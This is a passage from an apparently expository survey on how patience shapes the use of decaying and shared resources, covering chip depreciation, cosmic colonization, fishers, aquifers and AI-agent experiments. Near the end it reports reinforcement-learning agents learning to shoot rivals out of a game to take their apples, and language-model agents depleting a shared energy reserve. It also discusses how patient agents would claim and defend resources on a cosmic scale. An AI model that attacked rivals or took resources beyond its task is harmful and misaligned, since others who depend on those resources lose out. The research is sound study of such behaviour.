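The share of the stock that rivals take each year adds to δₚ. If living trees grow by 3% a year but rivals fell 20%, the agent loses 17% a year by leaving them. At the same prices, it should fell them and store the wood unless its discount rate is above 13%. Fencing the trees could be cheaper than felling them and storing the wood. For logs already felled, securing a claim stops losses to rivals but not rot. Moving the logs to a shed can reduce the rot, but if they rot at the same rate everywhere, the agent can avoid losses only by using them sooner.

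### Chips that grow old

The chips that run AI models lose value quickly, mostly because better chips come out. People dispute how quickly, because large technology companies spread a chip's cost over its expected useful life, and assuming a longer life raises their reported profits.

Amazon shortened the expected life of some of its servers in 2025, while Meta extended its own estimate, according to the National Law Review. Hudson Labs reports that Meta's change to 5.5 years reduced its reported depreciation by $2.29 billion over the first nine months of 2025. Amazon also retired some equipment early, at a cost of about $920 million in one quarter. The company blamed the faster pace of technology, particularly in AI, in a passage quoted by Behind the Balance Sheet. The chipmaker Nvidia defends a life of four to six years, while the investor Michael Burry argues for two to three.

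Very little of the decay in AI chips is physical. Zeoli (2026), in *How Long Does a GPU Last?*, reports that one computing center had to replace 0.36% of one type of Nvidia chip per year and 0.82% of a newer type. Google kept another type in service until nine years after its launch. But Zeoli also argues that a chip earns most of its money early. Princeton CITP's *AI Chip Lifespans* (2025) similarly predicts that old chips will find buyers, but at prices too low to justify a life of five or six years. Cooper (2026), in *Hyperscaler depreciation*, is not persuaded that the cloud companies' estimates of chip life are unreasonable.

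The disagreement matters less for a patient agent than for investors, because even the longer estimates imply a high decay rate. If a chip's yearly income falls by a constant percentage each year and reaches a tenth of its starting level after six years, the decay rate is 32% a year. If it takes three years, the rate is 54%.

| | Value today at r = 5% | Value today at r = 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| Field that yields 1 unit a year forever | 21 | 1,001 |
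| Chip that first yields 1 unit, then 32% less each year | 2.8 | 3.1 |
| Chip that first yields 1 unit, then 54% less each year | 1.8 | 1.9 |

Patience makes the field almost fifty times as valuable but raises the value of the chips by a tenth or less. The claim that patient agents value resources more therefore applies much more to land, mines and perhaps power plants than to computer chips. An agent that wants to run calculations in 2050 would do better to secure a site with a good power supply than to fill a warehouse with today's chips. Companies already treat sites and chips differently. Fortune (2026) reported that cloud companies want shorter first leases on data centers, with options to renew, instead of the traditional 10 to 15 years, because AI equipment typically lasts four to six years.

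An agent that owns chips has good reason to run them, since it can't store processor time and leaving a chip idle does little to lengthen its life. So a patient agent might run its chips at full capacity while leaving its forests and mines alone.

Chips can "decay" in several senses, though. *How Old Are Meta's AI Chips?* (Rajgopal, 2026) distinguishes what a chip earns for its owner, what a buyer would pay for it, and what it would cost to replace its computing capacity. When a better chip comes out, the last two fall, but the old chip can still do as many calculations as before. An agent that can always buy new chips therefore loses by stocking up too early, while one that expects someone to cut off its supply may reasonably hoard old ones.

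A shortage can temporarily reverse the decay. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* found that the price of renting Nvidia's H100 chip on a one-year contract rose from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026. Anyone who had locked in a long contract at the lower price gained from claiming early.

### Starlight and receding galaxies

The largest stocks discussed in this context are stars and galaxies. In *Astronomical Waste*, written long before his work on instrumental convergence, Bostrom (2003) pointed out that stars are burning fuel that nobody uses, and estimated how many potential human lives are lost by delaying space colonization. The Virgo Supercluster, a large group of galaxies that includes ours, has about 10¹³ stars. Bostrom assumed that an advanced civilization could use each star to power 10⁴² computer operations a second, and that simulating a human brain takes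 10¹⁷ operations a second. On these figures, about 10²⁹ potential lives are lost for every second of delay. If each star instead supported ten billion biological humans, the loss would still be over 10¹³ potential lives a second.

Bostrom nevertheless argues that safety matters far more than speed for an agent that values the whole future about equally. Galaxies last for billions of years, so a delay of a few decades loses only a tiny fraction of the total. He calculates that reducing the risk of never colonizing space by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than ten million years.

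The expansion of the universe causes a second kind of loss. Space between distant galaxies is stretching ever faster, so some galaxies are moving out of reach even for a probe traveling at the speed of light. Ord (2021), in *The Edges of Our Universe*, calculates that we could still affect galaxies that are now up to 16.5 billion light-years away, which is less than 5% of those we can see. Light leaving most of the galaxies in the Hubble Deep Field, a famous set of images, today will never reach us, according to the *Encyclopedia of Astrophysics* (2025). In about 150 billion years, our small group of galaxies will be cut off from all the others. A note in *The Superintelligent Will* concludes that an expanding agent's gains from colonization will eventually fall to zero. All this assumes that the expansion keeps accelerating, which Ord describes as well supported but not settled.

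Ord (2020), in *The precipice*, estimates that the number of galaxies a civilization could reach shrinks by only about one part in five billion a year. A civilization with no rivals that waited a thousand years to build better probes would lose one five-millionth of those galaxies, so even a slight improvement in the probes would justify the wait.

This loss would barely matter to an agent with a discount rate of 0.1% a year, which is five million times the decay rate. To that agent, a benefit that arrives in a million years is worth about 10⁻⁴³⁴ of the same benefit today. Exponential discounting does not stop such an agent from expanding, as Bostrom's argument about probes showed. But only an agent that hardly discounts the future could be motivated by concern about galaxies that will become unreachable in a billion years.

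How much a civilization loses by letting stars burn depends on its technology. Bostrom's calculation counts the starlight that nobody collects each year as waste. *That is not dead which can eternal lie* (Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković, 2017), a paper on waiting civilizations, treats a star more as a store of fuel. A typical star radiates away only about 0.07% of its mass over its whole life. If an advanced civilization could turn any kind of matter into energy, it could let the stars burn and still have more than 99.9% of the fuel. But burned hydrogen would be a much more serious loss if the civilization could use only starlight or hydrogen fusion.

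### Waiting for a colder universe

Sandberg and colleagues argue that a patient civilization might let the stars burn for a very long time. They call this aestivation, after the way some animals sleep through a hot summer. They offer it to explain why we see no aliens, since civilizations that have already claimed much of the universe might be waiting to use it.

The argument starts from Landauer's principle: every time a computer erases a bit of memory, it must release at least a certain amount of heat, proportional to the temperature of its surroundings. A computer can avoid most erasures by running reversible calculations, but it will still make occasional errors, and correcting them means erasing bits. The background radiation that fills space is now about 3 degrees above absolute zero and is getting colder as the universe expands, so a joule of energy should allow more computation later.

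The universe will stop cooling in about 1.4 trillion years, when it approaches its lowest possible temperature. By then, a joule could power 10³⁰ times as many erasures as it can today, so the mass of the Earth could power more computation than burning the whole observable universe could now. In another version of the calculation, colder surroundings stop helping after about 270 billion years, because quantum effects become the main source of errors.

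Using energy slowly would also help once the wait is over, because a civilization that uses it quickly heats itself up. In Sandberg and colleagues' model, the total number of erasures grows with the fourth root of the time available, so taking 10,000 times as long would allow ten times as much computation.

This plan requires extreme patience. A 10³⁰-fold gain over 1.4 trillion years is an average improvement of only about five parts in a hundred billion per year. An agent that values every calculation equally will wait only if its yearly discount rate is below that, which is about twenty million times lower than 0.1%. Any yearly risk of losing the stock effectively adds to the discount rate. Sandberg and colleagues reply that a mature civilization would have removed most risks and could keep many backup copies. It could also switch itself off while it waits. If it discounts the future by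 experienced time rather than calendar time, the time it spends switched off would not reduce the value it places on later calculations.

The civilization would still have to claim distant matter more than a trillion years before using it, because most other galaxies will be out of reach long before the universe is coldest. Sandberg and colleagues expect it to expand first and then settle down. They cite earlier work by two of them suggesting that the resources of one solar system could launch probes to nearly every other solar system in a sizable part of the visible universe. If so, claiming that matter would use up only a tiny part of the stock. The civilization would leave machines behind to stop newcomers from wasting its resources, and the expansion of space would help defend its borders by pulling neighbors apart.

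Whether a civilization should also bring the matter home depends on its goals. If it wants as many happy lives as possible, for example, it can create them wherever the matter is. If its parts need to stay in contact, it has to move matter before the expansion separates them, and moving a galaxy uses much of it as fuel. Sandberg and colleagues estimate that moving matter this way could give a supercluster about 2,700 times its original mass, but only 7.7% of the reachable mass would survive the process. This could still be worthwhile for a civilization that needs the matter at home, because it would lose all the matter it left in place.

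### Other places to put the heat

Bennett, Hanson and Riedel (2019), in *Comment on 'The aestivation hypothesis for resolving Fermi's paradox'*, argue that most of the gain from waiting doesn't exist. Erasing a bit moves a small amount of disorder, or entropy, out of a computer's memory. By Landauer's principle, this takes more energy at higher temperatures if the entropy has to go into the background radiation, but it can go elsewhere.

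Heat flowing from a hot object to a cold one can drive an engine that clears the computer's memory and moves the disorder into the cold object, until both objects are at the same temperature. The number of bits the civilization can erase depends on how far the objects are from equilibrium at the start, not on the temperature of outer space. One bit's worth of order erases one bit of memory, whether it is used today or in a trillion years.

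The present universe is full of matter far from equilibrium, such as hot stars near cold planets. Bennett and colleagues conclude that a civilization benefits from delaying computation only after it controls all the matter within reach and has used up all these differences. Suppose, for example, that all its matter is at one temperature, and the only difference left is between this matter and the colder radiation outside. By their formula, a civilization that waited until its matter was a hundred times as hot as its surroundings could erase about 300 times as many bits as one that acted when its matter was only twice as hot. A civilization that used each small difference as soon as it appeared would gain almost nothing from the cooling of its surroundings.

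The objection seems right about the thermodynamics. Sandberg confirmed that Bennett and colleagues had summarized the original argument fairly. Bennett and colleagues admit that their simple model leaves out features of a real expanding universe that might undermine both sides' conclusions.

It removes the main reason to use resources late but strengthens the case for claiming them early. A civilization could trap some of today's radiation in insulated containers, then exploit the temperature difference as the universe outside cools. Even cold, inert matter would be useful for the walls, so cooling gives the civilization another reason to control as much matter as possible.

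This also doesn't mean the civilization should use everything quickly. If a unit of order is equally useful at any date, a civilization with constant returns and no discounting has no preference about when to use it, and one with even slight impatience would use it now. But Bennett and colleagues note that driving a computer forward at a finite speed creates a kind of friction, which wastes less energy if each step takes longer. Because errors also build up over time, some intermediate speed would be best. A patient civilization short of usable energy would choose that speed even if it had plenty of computers that could run faster.

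### Colonists who burn what they find

The discussion so far has assumed that one civilization fully controls its territory. The economist Robin Hanson, one of Bennett's co-authors, had earlier studied the opposite case. *Burning the Cosmic Commons* (Hanson 1998) assumes that nobody can enforce property rights over empty star systems, so each goes to whoever lands first. Colonists land, grow, and launch probes, leaving some of the group behind. Their goals vary, and the fastest groups have enough time and distance to pull ahead.

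The colonists at the front will then be those whose goals and methods let them sustain the fastest advance. Any group that could keep up with the front while growing in numbers could have grown a little less and moved a little faster. The front therefore ends up moving so fast that only one of the probes launched from a star survives to found a new colony. Colonists spend nearly everything they produce on replacing themselves slightly farther out. The race for land wasted the winners' effort but left the land unharmed, whereas these colonists use up one star's resources to claim the next.

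Such colonists would take only the resources that allow fast growth and leave the rest, such as most of the starlight and the mass of the stars. They would look hurried, but Hanson finds that they have "infinite patience" about any investment whose returns keep up with the advancing front. A colony's value depends only on its distance from the front, so colonists discount a benefit for arriving far behind the front but not for arriving late. We couldn't infer impatience from their speed, just as we couldn't from the speed of users who empty a common pool.

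Hanson shows that under some conditions, colonists do better to wait, reinvesting what they have until growth at home starts to slow and then launching almost all their probes at once.

Reflective Disequilibrium (2012) considers how more careful colonists would fare under the pressure to go faster. It describes two neighboring civilizations that start to expand at the same time. One wants to fill star systems with happy people, and the other wants only to spread as fast as possible. The outcome depends mainly on how large an advantage the second civilization has.

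One of Hanson's assumptions suggests that the disadvantage of saving resources could be small. Suppose that each light-year of travel destroys the same fraction of the probes, and a colony must launch a trillion for one to arrive. A colony that keeps 90% of its resources for later and launches only a hundred billion can shorten the trip by a twelfth and still expect one to arrive. This would slow its advance by at most about 8%. If the whole expansion lasts only a few hundred such trips, the careful colonists can still claim a large share of the stars. In Hanson's model, though, the expansion lasts long enough that even a small disadvantage keeps them away from the front.

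Careful colonists might also arrive later and use what the first wave ignored. Hanson mentions this possibility, but adds that a second wave moving at less than 79% of the first wave's speed would reach less than half as much space.

The two visions of the far future therefore differ mainly in whether a civilization can enforce its claims. Sandberg and colleagues assume that it can control its own members and defend its territory, so it can claim galaxies with few resources and leave them almost untouched. Hanson's colonists lack both abilities, so someone else may take any star they leave alone. Hanson (2008) later wrote that how our descendants behave in space would depend on how strongly they coordinate during a crucial era.

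## What fishers, aquifers and laboratory commons show about patience

Models of common pools predict that a patient user takes less than an impatient one, though sometimes only slightly less. Researchers have looked for this difference among fishers, farmers who pump groundwater and volunteers in laboratories. Most of these people can take more or less from a shared stock but have no practical way to shut others out or take all of it. Their behavior is therefore evidence about how patience affects extraction and says very little about claims. (The Oklahoma settlers could shut others out, but nobody measured their patience.)

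### Chocolates and fishing nets

Fehr and Leibbrandt (2011), in *A field study on cooperativeness and impatience*, compared how Brazilian fishers behaved in experiments with how they fished. Fishing was the main source of income for all of them and often the only one, and anyone could use the fishing grounds. Fehr and Leibbrandt tested patience with a single choice between two chocolate pralines now and three after two hours, as Espín, Correa and Ruiz-Villaverde describe in *Patience predicts cooperative synergy*. They tested cooperativeness with a public goods game, in which each player can give up some money so that the group gains more in total.

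Fehr and Leibbrandt measured how heavily each fisher exploited the stock by the mesh size of his nets. A fine mesh catches small fish that would otherwise grow and breed, so it reduces later catches for everyone. As the theory predicts, fishers who were more patient or more cooperative in the experiments exploited the fishing grounds less. Patience and cooperativeness seem to be separate traits, because patient fishers did not contribute significantly more in the public goods game. This makes sense, since they played the game only once and had no later rounds to protect.

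Johnson and Saunders (2014), in *Time preferences and the management of coral reef fisheries*, interviewed 153 fishers and 197 scuba divers on the Caribbean islands of Curaçao and Bonaire. The average discount factor was 0.82 for fishers and 0.91 for divers. People's patience helped predict which ways of managing the reefs they preferred, though someone can support a fishing rule without fishing any less.

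### Patient fishers who catch more

Other field studies did not find the same link. In *External validity of artefactual field experiments*, Torres-Guevara and Schlüter (2016) ran similar tests in Tasajera, a village on Colombia's Caribbean coast, and compared the results with measures of each fisher's ecological impact. Neither impatience nor cooperativeness correlated robustly with how people fished.

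For *Time Preferences and Natural Resource Extraction Behavior* (2016), Javaid, Kulesz and colleagues asked fishers from ten villages in Zanzibar to choose between smaller payments soon and larger ones two weeks later, and analyzed the 188 who chose consistently. About a fifth were present-biased, meaning they were more impatient when the earlier payment was immediate. Contrary to the team's expectations, these fishers earned less per hour than the others, which the team took as a sign that they extracted less. The discount factor itself had no significant effect on earnings.

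The fishers also played a game in groups of six, in which they took tokens from a common fund over five rounds. In some groups, players were paid immediately for the tokens they took but two weeks later for the tokens left in the fund. Impatient players in these groups took less than patient ones, although impatience should have led them to take more. Players whose two-week discount factor was 0.5 lower took less by about 10% of the maximum. In groups that received all their payments immediately, patience made no difference.

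Javaid and colleagues explain this partly by Farzin's argument that patience makes investment cheaper. The gear that catches the most fish is expensive, and patient fishers are more willing to give up income now to buy it. Among the 160 fishers who could estimate what they had spent on gear, the more patient ones had spent more. *When Patience Leads to Destruction* (Javaid, Janssen and colleagues, 2017) applies the same reasoning to destructive fishing methods. A patient fisher has more reason to protect future catches, but is also more likely to have saved enough to buy destructive equipment.

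This is a plausible explanation for the earnings, but it can't explain the result of the game, because taking tokens doesn't require a boat. The team's other explanation is cognitive ability. Fishers who did well on a memory test were more patient and also took more tokens, perhaps because they were better at predicting what others would do. But if that were the whole explanation, patient players should also have taken more when all the payments came at once. The result of the game may not hold up in other places.

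In a laboratory experiment, Kölle and Lauer (2018), *Cooperation, Discounting, and the Effects of Delayed Costs and Benefits*, found that, as expected, people cooperated much less when only the benefits of cooperation were delayed and more when only the costs were. Impatience explained part of the change. Delaying the benefits also made people expect less cooperation from others and made them less willing to match it.

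### What these tests measure

None of these field tests measures how much a fisher cares about the state of the stock in ten years. Someone who values every praline equally but takes two now over three in two hours would, at a constant discount rate, value a praline tomorrow at less than a hundredth of one today. The average fisher in Zanzibar had a discount factor of 0.63 over two weeks. Compounded over a year, that would make a payment next year worth about six millionths of one today. People who discounted everything that steeply would never repair a boat, so the fishers' choices probably also reflect hunger, urgent bills or doubts about whether the researchers would come back.

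A noisy test makes a real link harder to find, so the Colombian result is only weak evidence that patience doesn't matter. The link may also be weak because a fisher can sell the catch and save the money. That fisher is like the users in Lane and Tornell's model, whose patience affected how much they saved but not how much they took. But most fishers in the Zanzibar sample lived close to subsistence, so new gear may have been one of the few ways they could save.

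Studies like these also miss people who have already given up fishing. *Die hard* followed fishers on an overfished lake and found that those who disliked risk were more likely to still be fishing 4 and 15 years later. The people still fishing a depleted lake may therefore differ from those who overfished it.

Patience could also affect how people respond to others who overfish. Cavalcanti and Leibbrandt (2017), in *Impulsivity, Voluntary Cooperation, and Denunciation among Fishermen*, studied 112 fishers on a Brazilian lake where the law bans catching small fish but officials rarely enforce it. The fishers chose between 1.5 reais immediately and 3 the next day. Of the 50 who took the money at once, 34 said they would report someone for catching even a very few small fish, compared with 30 of the 62 who waited.

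Agreements to conserve a stock usually need patient users, but here the impatient fishers said they were more willing than patient ones to punish a cheat. One possible reason is that reporting a cheat risks revenge later, and impatient people give later harm less weight. This was a survey, so the fishers might not have done what they said. In earlier experiments that Espín and colleagues summarize, however, patient people who cooperated also punished those who didn't, while impatient people who contributed little used punishment to get ahead of others.

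### The patience implied by pumping

Researchers can estimate how patient people are with a shared resource from how much groundwater they pump, without questioning them. When a farmer pumps more water today, the water table falls, so everyone who uses the aquifer must later lift water further and pay for more energy. In *Are We Consuming Too Much Groundwater?*, Greaney, Shapiro and Wagner (2026) used this tradeoff to estimate the patience implied by pumping in many of the world's roughly 3,400 aquifers.

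They measured extraction with remote sensing, and estimated how much an extra unit of water was worth to farms and how much energy it took to lift. They then asked what discount factor, β, would make a hypothetical single owner of each aquifer pump as much as the real users did, so a low implied β means fast pumping.

In 61% of aquifers, the implied β was below the kind of benchmark governments use to weigh costs and benefits to society over time. In 79%, it was below a benchmark based on the interest rate on safe government debt. By these standards, users pump most aquifers faster than is optimal. The implied β for the aquifers under California's Central Valley was 0.89, equivalent to a discount rate of about 12% a year.

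Californian farmers may not discount the future at 12%. Greaney and colleagues could explain the same pumping with users who have the higher β of the first benchmark but act as if 41% of future extraction costs depend on what others pump, which gives them less reason to save water.

For example, suppose that pumping one more unit today raises total costs by 1 a year forever, starting next year.

| | Discount rate | Share of the later costs that the user counts | Weight on the later costs when deciding |
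|---|---|---|---|
| Impatient sole owner | 12% | all | 8.3 |
| Patient user with neighbors | 3% | a quarter | 8.3 |
| Patient sole owner | 3% | all | 33.3 |

The first two would pump the same amount, so we can't distinguish them from pumping data alone. The implied β measures how well people manage an aquifer, and their patience is only one part of that.

Impatient users can also look patient. Many regions of India ration electricity, which limits how much groundwater farmers can pump. A farmer who cares only about this year's crop may then pump as slowly as a patient farmer with unlimited power. Expensive wells could have the same effect, just as expensive gear may hold back impatient fishers in Zanzibar.

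The speed of pumping can be misleading for another reason. Suppose rain adds one unit of water a year to each of two aquifers. One group of users lets its aquifer fall to 80% of capacity before settling down to pumping one unit a year, and the other lets its aquifer fall to 40%. Both groups now pump as much as the rain adds, so only the water level shows which group was in more of a hurry. Greaney and colleagues found that the median aquifer is in this kind of balance but holds too little water, so its users would do better to pump less for a while and let it refill.

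Greaney and colleagues concluded that pumping in most aquifers takes some account of later costs. Users who ignored the future would pump until another unit of water was worth only the energy needed to lift it, but the researchers found that it was usually worth more. This is weaker evidence of foresight where power or pumps are scarce, because rationing would also leave farmers wanting more water at the current cost.

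The 41% for the Central Valley also suggests that its farmers do not share a completely open pool. If thousands of farms had equal access to the water, each would attribute almost all future costs to other people's actions. Access may be less open partly because water often moves slowly underground, so a farmer who leaves water in place may keep much of it for later. The study's model leaves out such differences within an aquifer and treats each aquifer as a single tank with vertical sides.

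Overpumping costs less than one might expect. Greaney and colleagues estimate that the world's aquifers are worth at least $103 trillion and that poor management loses 2.6% of this value. If users ignored the future, they would eventually drain about a tenth of the aquifers. The loss is modest partly because pumping slows as water becomes more expensive to lift, and partly because losses in the distant future count for little at the benchmark discount rates. An owner with a discount rate of 0.1% would count those losses almost in full.

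### Shared stocks in the laboratory

In a laboratory, researchers can set β themselves, usually as the probability of another round, so they don't have to measure patience. They also know exactly what each player could see and how much each could take.

Vespa (2020), in *An Experimental Investigation of Cooperation in the Dynamic Common Pool Game*, tested whether people could conserve a stock that changed with their own choices. The players could in theory have reached the best joint outcome by punishing anyone who cheated, but they found it hard to cooperate. Even when cooperation would have paid well, the most common behavior was consistent with a Markov-perfect equilibrium, which involves no punishment. Cooperation was also uncommon in the experiment by De Luca and colleagues, among students who could have kept an agreement.

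So the models without threats describe many people's choices surprisingly well, given that people can remember who cheated. Vespa also found that fewer players' choices fit these models as the incentives to cooperate rose. Greater patience (a higher β) normally strengthens those incentives, so we should be more cautious about applying the models to very patient agents.

We can infer only so much from behavior that fits an equilibrium. A player who always takes a moderate amount from a large stock may have worked out the best reply to a rival, or may have picked a number that felt reasonable. These two players could behave very differently if the stock became scarce. How researchers classify players is one of the main subjects of Djiguemde's (2020) survey of such experiments.

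### Patience within a group and between groups

A fishing village can restrain its own members well and still compete fiercely with the next village for the same fish. Espín and colleagues studied a mild form of competition between groups among 96 business students in Granada, Spain. The students first solved economics problems alone, and the 15 best in each class earned bonus marks. They then solved more problems in groups, nearly all of three people, and the groups with the best average scores earned the bonus marks.

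The researchers compared each group's score with how well its members had done alone. Groups with more patient members gained more from working together. A follow-up task suggested that this may be because patient people tended to cooperate at first and then treat other group members as those members had treated them.

It is less clear how patience affects behavior toward rivals. Other experiments have linked impatience to a desire to beat others, which suggests that patient people might compete less aggressively. But they might also identify more strongly with their own group and become more hostile to outsiders. Even without hostility, a village whose members work well together could build a better fleet and catch more of the fish that its neighbors depend on.

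The Granada experiment can't settle this, because its students could compete only by solving problems better than the other groups. They couldn't take anything from a rival group or stop it from competing. In McBride and Skaperdas's experiment, where players could remove a rival for good, a longer future made them choose conflict more often.

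## What AI agents do in shared-resource experiments

Researchers can set an AI agent's patience, which they can't do with fishers or farmers. They have built a discount factor β into agents that learn from rewards and told language models which β to use. They have also given language models no β and compared their choices with those of a computed agent whose β is known. Greater patience made agents more aggressive in one experiment and more cooperative in another.

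### Apples and beams

In *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (2017), Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues had two agents collect apples in a simple computer game called Gathering. Each apple gave a reward of 1 to the agent that collected it, and a new one grew in its place after a fixed delay. Each agent could also fire a beam straight ahead, and an agent hit twice was out of the game for a set number of steps. Hitting a rival earned no reward, so the only reason to do it was to get more apples.

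The agents learned by trial and error over 40 million steps. Each used a neural network to estimate the discounted reward from each possible action, so the discount factor β was part of what the agent tried to maximize. β was normally 0.99 per step, so an apple 69 steps away counted half as much as an immediate one.

Leibo and colleagues measured aggression by how often the agents fired while both were in the game. This measure counts shots rather than hits, so poor aim can make an agent look more aggressive. Agents fired more when apples grew back slowly and when a rival who was hit stayed out of the game longer.

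Agents with a higher β also became aggressive more readily. Leibo and colleagues suggest that this is because the reward for removing a rival is delayed. For example, if each agent normally collects one apple per step, an attacker might collect nothing during a five-step attack, then two apples per step for the next 25 steps.

| β | Apples lost during the attack | Extra apples afterward | Net gain |
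|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 3.4 | 1.6 | −1.7 |
| 0.9 | 4.1 | 5.5 | 1.4 |
| 0.99 | 4.9 | 21.1 | 16.2 |

*Discounted to the start of the attack.*

In this example, the attack is worthwhile if the discount factor β is above about 0.87. Patient agents also gain more from a longer removal. If the rival stayed away for 100 steps instead of 25, the value of the extra apples would rise from 21 to 60 at a β of 0.99, but only from 5.5 to 5.9 at a β of 0.9.

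When apples were very abundant, even the agents with a higher β did not learn to attack. The apples grew back faster than one agent could collect them, so an agent gained nothing by having them to itself.

The investment explanation makes sense for Gathering, but it can't explain why agents with a higher β also cooperated less in a second game, Wolfpack, where neither player can remove the other. In Wolfpack, two wolves chase prey and earn more if both are nearby when one catches it, so one might expect a patient wolf to be more willing to wait for its partner. Perhaps β also affected how well the agents learned each game. Learning did matter in Gathering, where agents with larger neural networks were more aggressive, probably because aiming at a moving rival is harder to learn than picking apples.

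Agents in Gathering also have nothing to conserve, because an apple grows back after the same delay however many others are left. A patient agent therefore gains nothing by leaving apples uncollected, and the only way it can invest in future rewards is to attack other agents.

### A shared energy reserve

In 2017, Julien Pérolat and colleagues modeled how learning agents use a common-pool resource. Much of the recent work uses language models instead. In 2024, Giorgio Piatti and colleagues introduced GovSim, a simulation in which groups of language-model agents share a renewable resource, and found that most groups failed to preserve it.

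In *Draining the Energy Commons*, Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) looked for the point at which such agents start to overuse a resource. In each run, four copies of one model shared an energy reserve for 24 rounds. Each copy managed an electricity user that had 7.25 kilowatt-hours (kWh) to spare by day and needed 10 kWh at night. It could store its daytime surplus in its own battery or give it to the reserve. Even if it stored everything, it was 2.75 kWh short each night. It could request that amount from the reserve or switch off up to 3 kWh of its demand. Expensive grid power covered any remaining shortage.

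The reserve could hold 60 kWh, started with 30, and refilled fastest when it was half full. The prompt gave each agent the goal of keeping its own power on throughout the run. It included a warning that heavy use would reduce the reserve's future capacity for everyone, but no request to cooperate. The agents couldn't communicate and didn't know how long the run would be.

The researchers varied how fast the reserve refilled but kept the four agents' combined demand at 11 kWh a night. At its fastest, the reserve gained 13.75 kWh per round under abundance, 10 under scarcity and 9.17 under greater scarcity. Even under greater scarcity, the agents could have kept the reserve going if each had cut its use by about half a kilowatt-hour a night.

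All three model families preserved the reserve under abundance and overdrew it under scarcity. The table shows how far below half full the reserve was on average. A value of 0 means it never ended a night below half full, and 1 would mean it was always empty. The last column is from an extra test in which the reserve filled faster and demand was higher, with the same ratio between them as under greater scarcity.

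| | Scarcity | Greater scarcity | Greater scarcity, fast refilling |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.13 | 0.39 | 0.63 |
| Gemini-3.1-flash-lite | 0.24 | 0.46 | 0.63 |
| Grok-4.3 | 0.36 | 0.58 | 0.72 |
| Computed agents, β = 0.90 | 0.36 | 0.58 | 0.19 |
| Computed agents, β = 0.92 | 0.04 | 0.33 | 0.003 |
| Computed agents, β = 0.95 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Under greater scarcity, the reserve was almost completely depleted in 29 of 30 runs. The agents themselves bore the cost, buying at least 93% of their grid power in the second half of the run.

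The computed agents in the table follow the same rules, and each looks after only its own electricity supply. They conserve the reserve at a β of 0.95 and deplete it at 0.90. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues conclude that, judged by what happened to the reserve, the language models behaved like impatient optimizers. The researchers also calculated what a single planner would do for all four users. In the first two columns, the planner conserves the reserve even at a β of 0.90, so in those cases the reserve is depleted only when users are both impatient and acting as rivals.

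### Why this doesn't show what the models value

Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues say that the β of about 0.91 is not an estimate of the models' internal discount factor, and that limited planning, a poor understanding of how the reserve refills or a failure to coordinate could have produced the same result.

The last column of the table supports their caution. If the models had a fixed β and otherwise chose well, one value should roughly fit all three columns. In the first two columns, the models look like computed agents with a β between 0.90 and 0.92. In the last column, where the reserve refilled quickly, they depleted it far more than computed agents with a β of 0.90 would.

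When the researchers set Gemini to reason for longer under greater scarcity, its average shortfall fell from 0.46 to 0.10. The extra reasoning is more likely to have improved its planning than to have increased the weight it gave to future outcomes. The other two models did not improve, so longer reasoning is not a reliable remedy.

Another possible explanation is that the agents don't know how long the run will last and might reasonably expect it to be short. An agent that values every round equally, but thinks there is a 10% chance that the run will end after each one, should choose as if its β were 0.90.

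How patient a given β makes an agent also depends on the length of a round, which here is one day and one night. An agent with a β of 0.95 per day would give electricity a year from now about seven billionths of the weight of electricity today. So the computed agents that conserved the reserve are extremely impatient by the standards of most economic models. Conserving it requires little patience because overuse causes shortages within weeks.

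The experiment also leaves out some of the strongest reasons to overuse a resource. An agent couldn't request more energy than it needed that night, so it couldn't move the reserve into its own battery. The agents had no use for unlimited energy, whereas the bolt-maker had a use for unlimited steel.

### How patient language models seem when researchers ask

In choices between a smaller reward soon and a larger one later, the models that Rios-Sialer and colleagues tested seemed more patient than people.

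If this reflected a stable preference, we would expect such models to conserve a shared reserve well. But the energy experiment used different models and a different task, so the two results don't directly contradict each other. It is also doubtful that the preference is stable, since most models in *Sparks of Rationality* did not choose to wait more often as the reward for waiting rose.

A model may also answer such questions by predicting what a person would choose. *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance* (2025) includes a model's explanation of its choices between 20 cents in four weeks and a shrinking sum three weeks earlier. The model wrote that it had no preferences of its own and had estimated a discount rate common in human experiments, and that someone with no time preference would always wait for the later money. Such explanations can be wrong, but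 if this one is right, the test measured the model's predictions about people.

*EconEvals* (2025) tries to address some of these problems. It tests patience by having models choose between money now and more money one month to five years later. It also scores how consistent each model's choices are and how well the model handles a similar task with only one correct goal. Without these two scores, a model that chooses at random or can't do the arithmetic would appear to have some level of patience.

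Even when a model answers consistently, its answers may not predict what it does when it shares a resource. In *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026) gave three models standard choice tasks and then had them play three games, one with a common pool. In the choice tasks, the models gave about as much weight to a partner's payoff as to their own, and a lot of weight to the environment. In the games, they gave almost no weight to the partner's payoff, and they gave almost none to the environment in the common-pool game.

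Instructions didn't remove this gap. Models told to care only about the environment made choices that implied a weight on it of 0.95 out of 1 in the choice tasks but 0.42 in the common-pool game. These tests measured concern for others and for nature, so they are only indirect evidence about patience, but there is no obvious reason to expect stated time preferences to carry over better from choice tasks to games.

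Abels and colleagues also show how one could separate patience from foresight. Their statistical model of choice has one parameter for discounting and another for how often an agent looks only one step ahead. It allows for random lapses and a habit of repeating the last action. Several of these factors could explain a single short-sighted choice, so the researchers used 500 scenarios for each game, across which the factors would produce different patterns of choice.

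### Telling a model how patient to be

Another approach is to state β in the prompt. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026), a study of bargaining in supply chains, makes clear that the stated number is part of the task and isn't inferred from the model's choices or learned from the person the model acts for. The study also distinguishes the β that an agent applies between rounds of bargaining from the rate at which its owner discounts real time. Two AI agents can exchange offers within seconds, while the deal may depend on human approval that takes much longer.

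*Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (Zhu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) stated β in a game about reputation. Nine copies of a model met in random pairs. In each pair, one agent could give up 1 unit so that the other received 5. The two would never meet again, so the recipient couldn't return the favor, but it could post a public message about the donor for later partners to read.

Donors and recipients swapped roles after every round, so an agent that gave now could hope to receive 5 in the next round. If others help only those with a good reputation, giving is worthwhile when 5β is at least 1, which means β is at least 0.2. The researchers tested one value of β below this threshold and two above it.

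| Model | β = 0.1 | β = 0.5 | β = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1, reasoning mode | 0% | 80% | 100% |
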